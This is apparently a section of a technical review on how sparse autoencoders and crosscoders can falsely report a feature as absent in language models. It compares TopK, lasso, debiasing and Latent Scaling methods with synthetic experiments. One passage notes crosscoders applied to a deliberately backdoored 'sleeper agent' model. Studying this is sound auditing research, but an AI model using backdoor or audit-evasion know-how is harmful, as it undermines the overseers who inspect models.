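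Latents compete across inputs as well as within each input. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, some inputs had a single active latent and others had more than 80. This flexibility also lets a few inputs with very large activations take places that other inputs needed. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) calls this an "activation lottery", in which features with rare but extreme activations are selected over features with frequent, moderate ones. The paper proposes filtering out the rare spikes before selection. The fixed threshold used after training removes the direct competition between inputs, but by then the lottery has already influenced which features the dictionary contains.

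Researchers also have to choose $k$. Minder and colleagues used 100 for Gemma 2 2B and 200 for Llama 3.1 8B, and Jiralerspong and Bricken used 200. The method doesn't show how many features a token really has. If $k$ is larger than that number, the extra places go to latents whose features may not be present, so a zero becomes better evidence that a feature is absent, and an active latent becomes weaker evidence that one is present. A feature missing at $k = 100$ may appear at $k = 200$, so a claim of absence checked at only one value of $k$ is weak. Setting $\mu$ for an L1 crosscoder involves the same choice, although $k$ sets the average number of active latents directly.

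### Merged features

BatchTopK does not fix substitution and may make it worse. In the earlier example, the merged direction reduced the L1 penalty by 29%, but it halves the number of active latents, which is the quantity BatchTopK limits.

A crosscoder can merge two features that belong to different models. Suppose the chat model and the base model each have a feature that the other lacks, and the two features usually appear on the same inputs. The crosscoder can represent them with two exclusive latents or with one latent that has a decoder for each. The L1 penalty is the same either way, as in Latent Decoupling, but BatchTopK favors merging because it uses one active latent instead of two. The merged latent has two long decoders, so it gets the label "shared", which hides the fact that each model lacks the other's feature.

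The directions of the two decoders may reveal such a merger. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents whose base and chat decoders had very low or even negative correlation. They suspected the chat model was using an existing concept in a new way. Merged features could produce the same pattern, and decoder lengths alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### Selecting in one step

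TopK selection resembles one-step thresholding, which statisticians and engineers studied long before sparse autoencoders. One-step thresholding measures once how strongly each variable overlaps with the signal, then keeps the $k$ variables with the largest overlaps. Greedy selection also keeps $k$ variables but chooses them one at a time. Its usual form, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the variable that overlaps most with the residual, refits the coefficients of all the variables chosen so far, and repeats.

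Joel Tropp proved in *Greed Is Good* (2004) that orthogonal matching pursuit finds exactly the right variables in a noiseless signal if the sum in the irrepresentable condition stays below 1 for every pattern of signs. The same requirement is sufficient for L1 minimisation, so orthogonal matching pursuit has the same worst-case guarantee as the lasso, with the same limit of $1/(2q-1)$ on coherence.

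One-step thresholding needs more than this, because it never subtracts what it has already found. An active variable's measured strength is its own coefficient plus interference from the other active variables, and an inactive variable's measured strength is interference alone. With $q$ active variables, the interference on an inactive one can reach $q$ times the coherence times the largest coefficient. Adding up the worst cases for both kinds of variable, thresholding is certain to succeed only if

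$$\frac{\text{smallest active coefficient}}{\text{largest active coefficient}} > (2q-1) \times \text{coherence}.$$

Tropp's condition does not include the left-hand side. One-step thresholding can drop a feature because other features on the same input are much stronger, even without noise.

The average case is less severe but still unfavourable to weak features. In the random dictionary of 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, with 100 active features of typical strength 1, interference on each inactive latent has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/2{,}304}$, about 0.21. A feature of strength 1 outranks practically all the inactive latents. But about 600 inactive latents will by chance have a higher reading than a feature of strength 0.5, so that feature is unlikely to be among the top 100.

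The three examples used earlier for the lasso show how differently the methods can fail:

| Example | Lasso, λ = 0.1 | One-step thresholding, k = 2 | Greedy selection, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Yu's variables, true coefficients 2 and 3 | keeps both, plus the false one | drops the one with coefficient 2 | drops the one with coefficient 2 |
| Masking, coefficients 1 and −0.9 | drops the second | drops the second | keeps both |
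| Substitution, two true directions and their merger | keeps only the merger | keeps the merger and one true direction | keeps only the merger |

In the first example, the false variable has the highest measured strength (3.33, against 2 and 3 for the true variables), so it takes one of the two places. The lasso doesn't limit the number of variables and keeps all three. With $k = 3$, the other two methods would also keep both true variables. In the masking example, a larger $k$ can't help one-step thresholding, because the second variable's measured strength is exactly zero. The greedy method finds that variable after subtracting the first. In *A Comparison of the Lasso and Marginal Regression* (2012), Genovese and colleagues likewise concluded that neither thresholding nor the lasso is better in every case.

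The most relevant result for absence claims is "sure independence screening", which Fan and Lv published in 2008. They proved that if each active variable has a sizeable measured strength of its own, keeping enough of the variables with the largest measured strengths retains every active one with high probability. Masking violates this assumption. Fan and Lv recommended repeating the procedure on the residual to catch variables that the first pass misses, but a TopK autoencoder makes only the first pass.

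These results describe a TopK autoencoder only roughly, because it measures overlap with learned encoder vectors instead of the decoder directions. Training can adjust those vectors to cancel some of the interference, so the figure of 600 is probably too pessimistic. The comparison with the lasso also makes L1 crosscoders look better than they are. They too have a single-pass encoder, so they share the lasso's advantage in the first example only as far as the encoder has learned to approximate an exact solver.

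## What debiasing can recover

The lasso shrinks coefficients in a predictable way, so statisticians have been able to propose several corrections. Most of these aim to improve the estimates of the coefficients that remain nonzero. Many cannot turn a zero back into a nonzero number, so they can't be used to check whether a zero is right.

### Corrections that only resize

The simplest correction selects variables with the lasso and then refits them by ordinary least squares, with no penalty. *DebiNet* (2020) states that each selected variable then gets its least-squares coefficient, while any variable the lasso set to zero stays at zero. In the earlier example with perpendicular variables, the lasso turned strengths of 0.08, 0.5 and 2 into 0, 0.4 and 1.9. Refitting gives 0, 0.5 and 2.

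If variables overlap, refitting may not even correct the sizes of the coefficients. In the masking example, the true coefficients were 1 and −0.9, and the lasso returned 0.09 and 0. Refitting the surviving variable raises its coefficient only to 0.19. In the substitution example, the lasso left a small residual. Refitting by least squares gives the merged variable a coefficient of exactly $\sqrt{2}$, which removes the residual and so hides the fact that the description is wrong.

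Early repairs to L1 autoencoders also adjusted the size of activations. In *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs* (2024), Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey proposed rescaling the latents of a trained autoencoder. This can correct an activation that is too small, but it leaves an activation of zero unchanged.

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a gated autoencoder, which computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and applies the L1 penalty only to the firing decision. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, this removed the overall shrinkage in the main settings they studied. Removing shrinkage accounted for only a small part of the improvement in reconstruction, and most of the improvement was associated with better learned directions. Better directions may well prevent some false zeros,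 but a penalty still governs which latents fire, so the autoencoder can still miss a faint feature.

Debiasing does not help a TopK autoencoder, because TopK does not shrink the strengths of the features it selects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that TopK returns the full strength of any feature it selects when the feature directions are perpendicular and have length one. TopK therefore understates a feature's strength only when it fails to select that feature.

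### Penalties that change the selection

The adaptive lasso, which Hui Zou proposed in 2006, runs the lasso twice. The second run divides each variable's penalty by the size of its first estimate:

$$\min_{\mathbf{b}}\; \frac{1}{2}\Big\|\mathbf{y} - \sum_j b_j \mathbf{d}_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \frac{|b_j|}{|\hat\beta_j^{\,\mathrm{init}}|}.$$

The second run then shrinks large coefficients only slightly. A first estimate of zero would make the penalty infinite, so van de Geer, Bühlmann and Zhou (2010), in *The adaptive and the thresholded Lasso for potentially misspecified models*, exclude such variables from the second run. Every zero from the first run survives, and the second run usually adds more. They show that, under suitable conditions on the variables, the method predicts about as well as the lasso with far fewer false positives. However, it cannot recover variables that the first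 run wrongly set to zero. To select exactly the right set, the adaptive lasso still needs a weighted version of the irrepresentable condition, which van de Geer and colleagues call "still quite restrictive".

The first estimate could come from a method that never returns an exact zero, such as regression with a squared penalty. But in the masking example, even a perfect first estimate would not recover the masked variable at $\lambda = 0.1$. The weights would be 1 and 1/0.9, which raises the limit for the masked variable from 0.1 to 0.111. Its overlap with the residual is only 0.081 in size, so its coefficient stays at zero. Chaudhry and colleagues train autoencoders with adaptive weights and a squared penalty, a method they call the adaptive elastic net.

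Non-convex penalties can bring a variable back. Their slope falls to zero for large coefficients instead of staying at $\lambda$. Under the minimax concave penalty (MCP), which comes from *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty* (2010), the slope at a coefficient of size $t$ is

$$\rho'(t) = \max\Big(\lambda - \frac{t}{\gamma},\; 0\Big).$$

The penalty's slope starts at $\lambda$, so small coefficients can still become zero. The slope reaches zero at $\gamma\lambda$ and stays there. The smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD) keeps the slope at $\lambda$ until the coefficient reaches $\lambda$, and then reduces it.

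A common way to fit such a penalty is to start from the lasso solution, set each variable's weight to the penalty's slope at its current estimate, solve the weighted lasso, and repeat. Unlike the adaptive lasso, this procedure gives a variable at zero the ordinary weight $\lambda$, so the variable can still become nonzero. In the masking example with $\gamma = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the estimates go from (0.09, 0) to (0.16, −0.04), then (0.34, −0.22), (0.88, −0.77) and finally the correct (1, −0.9).

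With $\gamma = 6$, the same procedure gets stuck at (0.108, 0). The correct answer has a lower total loss (0.060 against 0.090), but both are local minima, and the lasso starts the search next to the wrong one. With $\gamma = 11$, the only minimum has the false zero. The outcome therefore depends on $\gamma$, which nobody could choose correctly without knowing the answer.

*Support recovery without incoherence* (Loh and Wainwright, 2014) shows that penalties of this kind can select exactly the right variables at every point where the search could stop, even without the irrepresentable condition. The result requires the squared error to curve upwards along sparse combinations of variables, which rules out near-dependence much as the sparse Riesz condition does. It also requires the beta-min condition, which a faint feature does not meet.

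Substitution violates the curvature requirement because the variables are linearly dependent. Non-convex penalties may make matters worse in this case. They add the same fixed amount for each large coefficient, so they favour the merged variable as strongly as BatchTopK does.

### The debiased lasso

The debiased lasso doesn't try to select variables. It takes the lasso's answer, zeros included, and adds a correction to every coefficient. Three groups developed it at about the same time: Zhang and Zhang (2011), in *Confidence Intervals for Low-Dimensional Parameters in High-Dimensional Linear Models*; van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2013), in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*; and Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*. All three papers reached journals in 2014.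 The estimate is

$$\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}^{\,\mathrm{d}} = \hat{\boldsymbol\beta} + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{X}^\top(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{X}\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}).$$

The columns of $\mathbf{X}$ are the variables, and the term in brackets is the residual. $\mathbf{M}$ approximates the inverse of the Gram matrix $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}/n$, which measures how much the variables overlap. For variables of length one, the factor $1/n$ drops out. The formula becomes $\hat{\boldsymbol\beta} + \mathbf{M}\mathbf{D}^\top\mathbf{r}$, and the Gram matrix of all the variables is $\mathbf{G} = \mathbf{D}^\top\mathbf{D}$.

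In the masking example, the two variables' overlaps with the residual are 0.1 and −0.081. Two variables with a correlation of 0.9 have an exact inverse Gram matrix, so

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.09 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ -0.081 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The correction restores both coefficients, including the one that the lasso had set to zero.

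Nearly all of the recovery comes from $\mathbf{M}$. If we replace it with the identity matrix, which ignores the overlap between variables, the estimates are 0.19 for the neighbour and −0.081 for the masked variable. In general, without $\mathbf{M}$, the correction to a coefficient the lasso set to zero is that variable's overlap with the residual, which can't exceed $\lambda$ in magnitude. The masked variable's correction is small here because the lasso left out 0.91 of its neighbour's coefficient. With a correlation of 0.9, that missing part adds 0.819 to the masked variable's overlap with the residual and cancels most of its −0.9.

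The example is easier than real problems because its $\mathbf{G}$ has an exact inverse, so the lasso's answer cancels out of the formula, leaving ordinary least squares. With more variables than observations, $\mathbf{G}$ has no inverse and $\mathbf{M}$ can only approximate one. Zhang and Zhang build $\mathbf{M}$ one variable at a time, by running a lasso of that variable on all the others and keeping the part the others don't explain. Van de Geer and colleagues do essentially the same. Javanmard and Montanari instead look for the row of $\mathbf{M}$ that gives the least noise while keeping every entry of $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{G} - \mathbf{I}$ below a set limit. If no such row exists, their algorithm uses the identity matrix instead.

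The error that remains has two parts:

$$\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}^{\,\mathrm{d}} - \boldsymbol\beta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{D}^\top\boldsymbol\varepsilon + (\mathbf{M}\mathbf{G} - \mathbf{I})(\boldsymbol\beta - \hat{\boldsymbol\beta}).$$

The term with $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ is noise, and its size is easy to calculate. The other term is leftover bias, which for any one coefficient is at most the largest entry of $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{G} - \mathbf{I}$ times the lasso's total error. When $\mathbf{M}$ is the identity, that largest entry is the coherence.

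This method also fails under substitution. The Gram matrix has no inverse in that case, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero the lasso's residual vanishes, so the correction vanishes too for any fixed $\mathbf{M}$. Nelson and colleagues warn that several sparse descriptions can fit equally well even with a fixed dictionary. When that happens, there may be no single true coefficient to recover.

### From "absent" to "smaller than a stated size"

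If the leftover bias is negligible, the estimate is approximately normal around the true coefficient, which gives a 95% confidence interval:

$$\hat\beta^{\,\mathrm{d}}_j \pm 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{(\mathbf{M}\mathbf{G}\mathbf{M}^\top)_{jj}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each observation. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.05 and a variable perpendicular to all the others gets a debiased estimate of 0.02. The interval runs from −0.08 to 0.12. Instead of reporting that the variable is absent, an analyst can report with 95% confidence that its coefficient is no larger than 0.12 in size.

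The square root is the factor by which overlap weakens that statement. It is 1 for a perpendicular variable, 2.3 for one that has a correlation of 0.9 with a single other variable, and 7 when that correlation is 0.99. In the masking example with the same noise, an estimate of −0.9 has an interval from about −1.12 to −0.68, which clearly excludes zero. If the true coefficient had been zero, we could have claimed only that it was smaller than roughly 0.22.

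These intervals do not need a beta-min condition, as *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models* (2012) also notes. Zhang and Zhang consider this the main advantage over selecting variables, since real data often contain many weak signals. The method has little power to detect a small coefficient, but that coefficient no longer invalidates the conclusions about the others. The intervals therefore screen each variable using its own threshold, calculated from the data, instead of the single worst-case threshold in Zhang and Huang's theorem.

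The intervals require a sparser model than lasso estimation does. With $q$ active variables among $p$, the lasso estimates well when $q$ is small compared with $n/\log p$. Javanmard and Montanari require $q$ to be small compared with $\sqrt{n}/\log p$, because the remaining bias, relative to the noise, grows with $q\log p/\sqrt{n}$. Van de Geer and colleagues require the same and also assume that each variable depends directly on only a few others. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026), a review and replication, still states the same sparsity requirement.

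The noise must be independent of the variables, and its standard deviation must be known or reliably estimated, but the noise need not be exactly normal. *Inference in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2021) points out that rescaling individual variables changes the debiased lasso's answer, so an analyst of autoencoders would have to fix the lengths of the decoder directions first.

The 95% coverage of an interval also applies to only one coefficient at a time. An analyst who checks one latent chosen in advance can use the interval unchanged. For all 73,728 latents at once, a simple correction for the number of intervals raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to about 5.

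### Could this work on a sparse autoencoder?

Researchers seem to have rarely or never applied the debiased lasso to sparse autoencoders or crosscoders. The methods for autoencoders described above resize activations or change the penalty, and none of them computes $\mathbf{M}$ or a confidence interval. The claims below about how the debiased lasso would perform are therefore inferences from the theory.

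For a silent latent on one token, the Gemma-sized dictionary gives 73,728 variables and 2,304 observations, so $n/\log p$ is about 206 and $\sqrt{n}/\log p$ is about 4.3. An autoencoder with 100 active latents is below the first limit, where the lasso might estimate well, but far above the second, where the intervals lose their guarantee. These limits are only orders of magnitude because the theorems don't specify the constants. Still, the leftover bias could easily be larger than the noise, which would make the interval too narrow.

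The noise is also a problem, because it includes any feature that the dictionary lacks. $\mathbf{M}$ can correct for overlap between variables in the dictionary but not for their overlap with a direction outside it.

Part of the method might still be useful where the interval has no guarantee. The square-root term in the interval would show which latents have close neighbours, and therefore which zeros to trust least. This term requires $\mathbf{M}$, which depends only on the dictionary, so researchers could compute $\mathbf{M}$ once and reuse it on every token. A claim about one latent needs only one row of $\mathbf{M}$. *Fast Debiasing of the LASSO Estimator* (2025) is one attempt to reduce the computation.

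Debiasing is much more promising for a zero decoder in a crosscoder, where every token is an observation. Minder and colleagues used fifty million tokens for their tests, which gives nearly 700 observations per latent in a dictionary of this size. With that much data, the Gram matrix of the activations has an exact inverse once dead latents and latents whose activations are exact linear combinations of others' are removed. Researchers could keep the activations fixed and refit all the base decoders by ordinary least squares, without assuming sparsity.

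Refitting would undo Complete Shrinkage. In the earlier example with strengths of 1 and 0.25, it would restore both decoders to their correct lengths. Unlike the refit after a lasso, it would have to include the decoders that training had set to zero. It could not recover a latent that the encoder never activates.

### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues test zero decoders with a simpler regression, Latent Scaling, which they adapted from Wright and Sharkey's rescaling. It takes a chat-only latent's activations and chat decoder and looks for the multiple of them that best explains the base model's activations:

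$$\beta^{\mathrm{base}}_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{chat}}_j - \mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{chat}}_j \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{base}}(x_i)}{\|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{chat}}_j\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

If the base model lacks the feature, $\beta^{\mathrm{base}}_j$ should be near zero. Minder and colleagues expect some overlap with other features even then, so they divide by $\beta^{\mathrm{chat}}_j$, the same quantity computed for the chat model. The ratio, $\nu_j = \beta^{\mathrm{base}}_j/\beta^{\mathrm{chat}}_j$, is near 0 for a feature found only in the chat model and near 1 for one that both models have equally.

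A high overall ratio shows that a chat-only label is wrong but does not show why. To find out, they repeat the calculation with other targets in place of the activations:

| Ratio | What the latent has to explain in each model | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, $\nu$ | the model's activations | the base model has the feature |
| Error, $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ | the activations minus the contributions of all other latents | Complete Shrinkage |
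| Reconstruction, $\nu^{r}$ | the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations | Latent Decoupling |

The target for the error ratio includes the tested latent's own contribution, because otherwise a latent that worked perfectly in the chat model would have nothing left to explain there. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

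They explain what $\beta$ measures with a simplified case. Suppose the latent's activation is always 0 or 1, its decoder has length one, and the target contains the concept either at strength $\alpha$ or not at all. The formula then reduces to

$$\beta = \alpha \times P(\text{concept present in the target} \mid \text{latent active}).$$

A ratio of 0.4 could mean that the base model always has the concept at 40% of its strength in the chat model, or that it has the concept at full strength on only 40% of the tokens where the latent fires. In either case, the latent can pass the test as chat-specific if other latents carry the concept in the base model. Passing therefore puts a joint limit on the concept's strength and frequency in the base model, but doesn't show that the concept is absent.

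### What Latent Scaling leaves uncorrected

Latent Scaling resembles the debiased lasso, though this comparison is an inference that Minder and colleagues do not make. For the error ratio, the target is the residual plus the latent's contribution. Regressing this target on the latent gives the latent's current coefficient plus the scaled overlap between the latent and the residual. This is the debiasing formula with the identity in place of $\mathbf{M}$, the version that returned −0.081 for a coefficient of −0.9.

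The overall ratio doesn't subtract what other latents explain. Zhang and Zhang analyse this kind of regression on a single variable and show that every other variable that overlaps with it adds a bias proportional to the other variable's coefficient, so the bias has no upper limit even when only two variables are active. For latents, the overlap is the product of how often they fire together and how closely their directions align. Another latent can therefore bias the test only if it sometimes fires with the tested latent and their directions are at least partly aligned.

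Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. A second feature has strength 1 in both models, is present on 80% of the tokens where the latent fires, and has a direction whose inner product with the latent's is −0.5. It lowers both estimates by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4:

$$\beta^{\mathrm{base}} = 0.4 - 0.4 = 0, \qquad \beta^{\mathrm{chat}} = 1 - 0.4 = 0.6, \qquad \nu = 0.$$

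The correct ratio is 0.4, so the test itself has produced a false absence. If the inner product is +0.5 and the base model lacks the latent's feature, the estimates are 0.4 for the base model and 1.4 for the chat model, and the ratio is 0.29 instead of 0. Dividing by the chat estimate reduces this error but does not remove it.

Slightly more interference in the negative example would have made the base estimate negative. Minder and colleagues drop latents with negative base estimates, which they suspect are artefacts of complex interactions between latents. They found only 47 in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 46 of them in the reconstruction test, and none in their BatchTopK crosscoder. Cancellation strong enough to reverse a sign is therefore rare, but the count excludes cases where interference lowers an estimate without making it negative.

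More text would not help, because chance error is already tiny with 50 million tokens. A confidence interval calculated from this regression alone would be very narrow but could still exclude the true value.

Minder and colleagues also compare the ratios with how much each scaled latent reduces the squared error in the two models, and find a strong correlation. This is weaker support than it seems, because much of the correlation follows from the algebra. In a least-squares fit of this kind, the squared error falls by $\beta^2$ times the squared size of the latent's unscaled contribution. That contribution is the same for both models, so the ratio of the two reductions is $\nu^2$. Expressing the reductions as fractions of each model's original error only multiplies this by the ratio of those errors. Any bias in $\nu$ therefore affects both sides of the comparison.

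Adding $\mathbf{M}$ to Latent Scaling would only partly solve the problem, because correcting for other latents can remove the evidence of Latent Decoupling. Suppose a crosscoder has split a shared feature into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that usually fire together. A regression on both would attribute the feature in the base model entirely to the base-only latent. It would correctly give the chat-only latent a coefficient of zero, since that latent adds nothing further. A regression on the chat-only latent alone would find the feature. The reconstruction ratio can therefore detect decoupling because it doesn't correct for the other latents. For Complete Shrinkage, the full least-squares refit would be the better test.

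The refit would also avoid a limitation of all three ratios, which measure the feature in the base model only along the chat decoder's direction. If fine-tuning has rotated a feature by 60 degrees, the base model's version appears at half its real strength, and at 90 degrees it does not appear at all. Refitting estimates every coordinate of the base decoder, so it could find the feature in its old direction.

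## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

A false absence is a zero in the dictionary's output for a feature that the model represents, so counting false absences requires a complete list of what the model represents. Nobody has such a list for a language model. Researchers can check whether a latent activates on sentences that contain flattery, but if it doesn't, the model may not have represented the flattery. With synthetic data, researchers have the list because they generate the activations themselves. A program picks the feature directions, decides which features are on for each input, and adds up their directions, each scaled by a strength, to make an activation vector. The researchers then train a dictionary on the vectors alone and compare its zeros with the list.

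Benchmarks for real models are a poor substitute for tests on synthetic data with known features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested several measures from SAEBench, the usual benchmark suite, on autoencoders whose true quality was known because they were trained on synthetic data. At some settings, one measure, which scores how well deleting latents removes a spurious correlation, tended to rank worse autoencoders higher. On a real model, scores on another measure fell as autoencoder training went on.

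The assumptions used to generate synthetic data may be wrong. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that a method is unlikely to work on a real model if it fails on synthetic data where every feature is a direction by construction. Success on synthetic data doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a real model, though. Error rates don't carry over either, because they depend on how many features there are and how they overlap, which nobody knows for language models.

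### When latents are scarce

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated pairs of models with both shared and exclusive features, and trained L1 crosscoders on them. In one simulation, the models had 300 shared features and 75 exclusive to each, 450 in all, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. Another simulation had 500 shared features and 100 exclusive to each model, but the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents. There, the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones, as they are in real crosscoders.

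This fits their explanation, described earlier, that exclusive latents cover several unrelated features when they compete with shared latents for a place in the dictionary. If a latent responds to three features that only the chat model has, an auditor who looks for a latent specific to one of them will not find it, even though the crosscoder has partly captured that feature.

The competition is a little surprising, since 1,024 latents are enough to give each of the 700 features its own. Perhaps some latents were duplicates or never activated. Dictionaries trained on real models probably have far fewer latents relative to the number of features, so competition could be stronger there.

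In these simulations, the number of latents exclusive to each model followed the true proportions. This is mildly reassuring about L1 crosscoders, but the researchers did not report how many individual latents were mislabeled. The simulations also left out one of the main causes of mislabeling, because whenever a shared feature was on in one model, it was on in the other too. When the researchers relaxed this constraint, shared features that were rarely on in both models at once were labeled exclusive, as described earlier.

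Their remedy for mixed latents is to designate a small set of latents as shared. Each designated latent has the same decoder in both models and a much lower penalty. If $S$ is the designated set and $F$ contains the rest, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda_S \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\| \;+\; \lambda_F \sum_{j \in F} f_j(x) \sum_m \|\mathbf{d}^m_j\|, \qquad \frac{\lambda_S}{\lambda_F} \approx 0.1 \text{ to } 0.2.$$

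The designated latents can be active often with little penalty, so they account for much of what the two models have in common and leave the other latents freer to represent differences. On real models, the researchers designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents. In a comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, and in another involving a deliberately backdoored "sleeper agent" model, the exclusive latents were then active about as often as the shared ones and were easier to interpret.

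With this change, a designated latent cannot have a zero decoder in only one model, so Complete Shrinkage cannot falsely label it exclusive. But if a designated latent learns a feature that only the chat model has, its decoder will be equally long in the base model, which hides the feature's absence there. The two models also still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, so the change probably did not remove the cause of that symmetry.

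### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken went further with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves a block of latents for each model and shares the rest. A latent in model A's block reads and helps rebuild only A's activations. Errors in rebuilding B's activations therefore don't affect the latent's training, and nothing pushes it towards features that are useful in both models.

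The test of the design used 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. Model A and model B had 51 exclusive concepts each and shared the other 1,946. Each concept had its own frequency, and some tended to occur together. A random linear transformation and a shift, applied to model B's directions, imitated a difference in architecture. The test compared three crosscoders, all using BatchTopK and trained on 800 million pairs of activation vectors: the standard one, the dedicated one, and a version of the designated-shared design that allows more active latents instead of lowering a penalty.

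The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the other two, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also produced more false positives in most settings. Jiralerspong and Bricken counted the two kinds of false positive separately: shared concepts labelled exclusive, which are false absences, and latents that match no concept.

The design makes some false positives hard to avoid. If A's block has 100 latents and A has only 51 exclusive concepts, each of the other 49 latents must duplicate an exclusive concept, represent a shared one, match nothing or never activate. Nobody knows the right block size for a real pair of models.

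Exclusive concepts are also rare, so even a low error rate can put many false entries on the list of them. Suppose a crosscoder finds all 51 of A's exclusive concepts but wrongly labels 1% of the shared concepts as exclusive to A. That adds 19 false entries, which make up more than a quarter of the list.

The dedicated design shortened the delay in learning exclusive concepts but did not remove it. A missing exclusive latent may therefore mean only that training stopped too soon. This matters for real models, because Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoders for those models on 100 million pairs, an eighth as many as in the simulation, with dictionaries of 131,072 latents.

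The experiment did not include an L1 crosscoder, so it provides little evidence about them. It also omits the conditions that lead to Latent Decoupling, because a shared concept is always active in both models at once. The false-positive rates might well be higher on real models, where fine-tuning can change when a concept is active.

### When every direction overlaps

The crosscoder simulations used random directions, most of which overlap only slightly. Chaudhry and colleagues tested single-model autoencoders on directions that overlap by a chosen amount. In their "spiked" model, each direction is a mixture of its own random direction $\mathbf{u}_j$ and a direction $\mathbf{v}$ common to all of them:

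$$\mathbf{d}_j \propto \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\mathbf{u}_j + \sqrt{\rho}\;\mathbf{v}.$$

Two such directions typically have an inner product of about $\rho$. The simulation had 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, and each input had exactly 16 active features with strengths between 1 and 3.

When $\rho$ was 0, all the methods reconstructed the data about equally well. When it was 0.9, TopK lost nearly all its latents:

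| Active latents | Method | Dead latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 16 | TopK | 97.7% | 47.0% |
| about 16 | Adaptive elastic net | 40.9% | 50.7% |
| about 32 | TopK | 96.5% | 54.7% |
| about 32 | Adaptive elastic net | 41.0% | 66.5% |

Assuming the dictionary had 1,024 latents to match the 1,024 features, TopK had about 24 working latents in the first row, so at least 1,000 features had no latent of their own. The adaptive elastic net had about 605 working latents, so at least 419 features had none.

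These are only minimum counts, since a working latent need not match a true feature. Chaudhry and colleagues knew the true directions but measured reconstruction, sparsity and the number of working latents, not how many features each method found. A rough calculation from their settings suggests that variation along $\mathbf{v}$ alone accounts for about 41% of the variance. The methods in the first two rows explain little more than that, so neither may have separated many individual features, even though they differ greatly in their number of working latents.

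Two choices also make TopK look worse than it would in normal use. The researchers left out the auxiliary loss that usually revives dead latents, and they set the inner product between every pair to 0.9, which is extreme. In the TopK dictionaries they trained on Llama 3.1 8B, 90% of latents had an inner product of at most 0.44 with their nearest neighbour.

The results for plain L1 are mostly qualitative. At $\rho = 0.9$, L1 was very sensitive to the penalty and swung between solutions with many shrunken latents and solutions with almost no active ones. There is no count of dead latents or recovered features for L1, so the experiment cannot show whether L1 or TopK produces more false absences.

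### The adaptive elastic net autoencoder

The adaptive elastic net autoencoder, as mentioned earlier, adds adaptive weights $w_j$ and a squared penalty to the L1 loss:

$$\frac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j w_j f_j + \lambda_2 \sum_j f_j^2, \qquad w_j = \left(\frac{\bar f_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\bar f_j}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $\bar f_j$ is a running average of the latent's activation over all inputs, and $\bar f_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the mean of $\bar f_j$ over the most active latents, usually the top 5%. The method keeps each weight between 0.01 and 10. It uses equal weights for the first few thousand training steps, so that a latent with a bad start is not heavily penalized before it has learned anything. The squared penalty limits how much a slight change in the input can change the best activations, which should make them easier for a single-pass encoder to learn.

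The weights heavily penalize features that are strong but rare, because $\bar f_j$ averages over all inputs and so is low for them. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value used for Llama, a latent whose average is a hundredth of the reference value gets the maximum weight of 10. (One passage in the paper describes frequent latents as getting the heavier penalty, but under the formula rare latents get it.) The main theorem, that the method eventually identifies every true feature, assumes that each feature's average activation stays above a fixed positive amount. That assumption excludes the rarest features, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to find.

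Chaudhry and colleagues also trained the method on two real models, with 4,096 latents for Pythia 70M and 131,072 for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Active latents | Dead latents: TopK | Dead latents: adaptive | Variance explained: TopK | Variance explained: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Pythia 70M | about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
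| Pythia 70M | about 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
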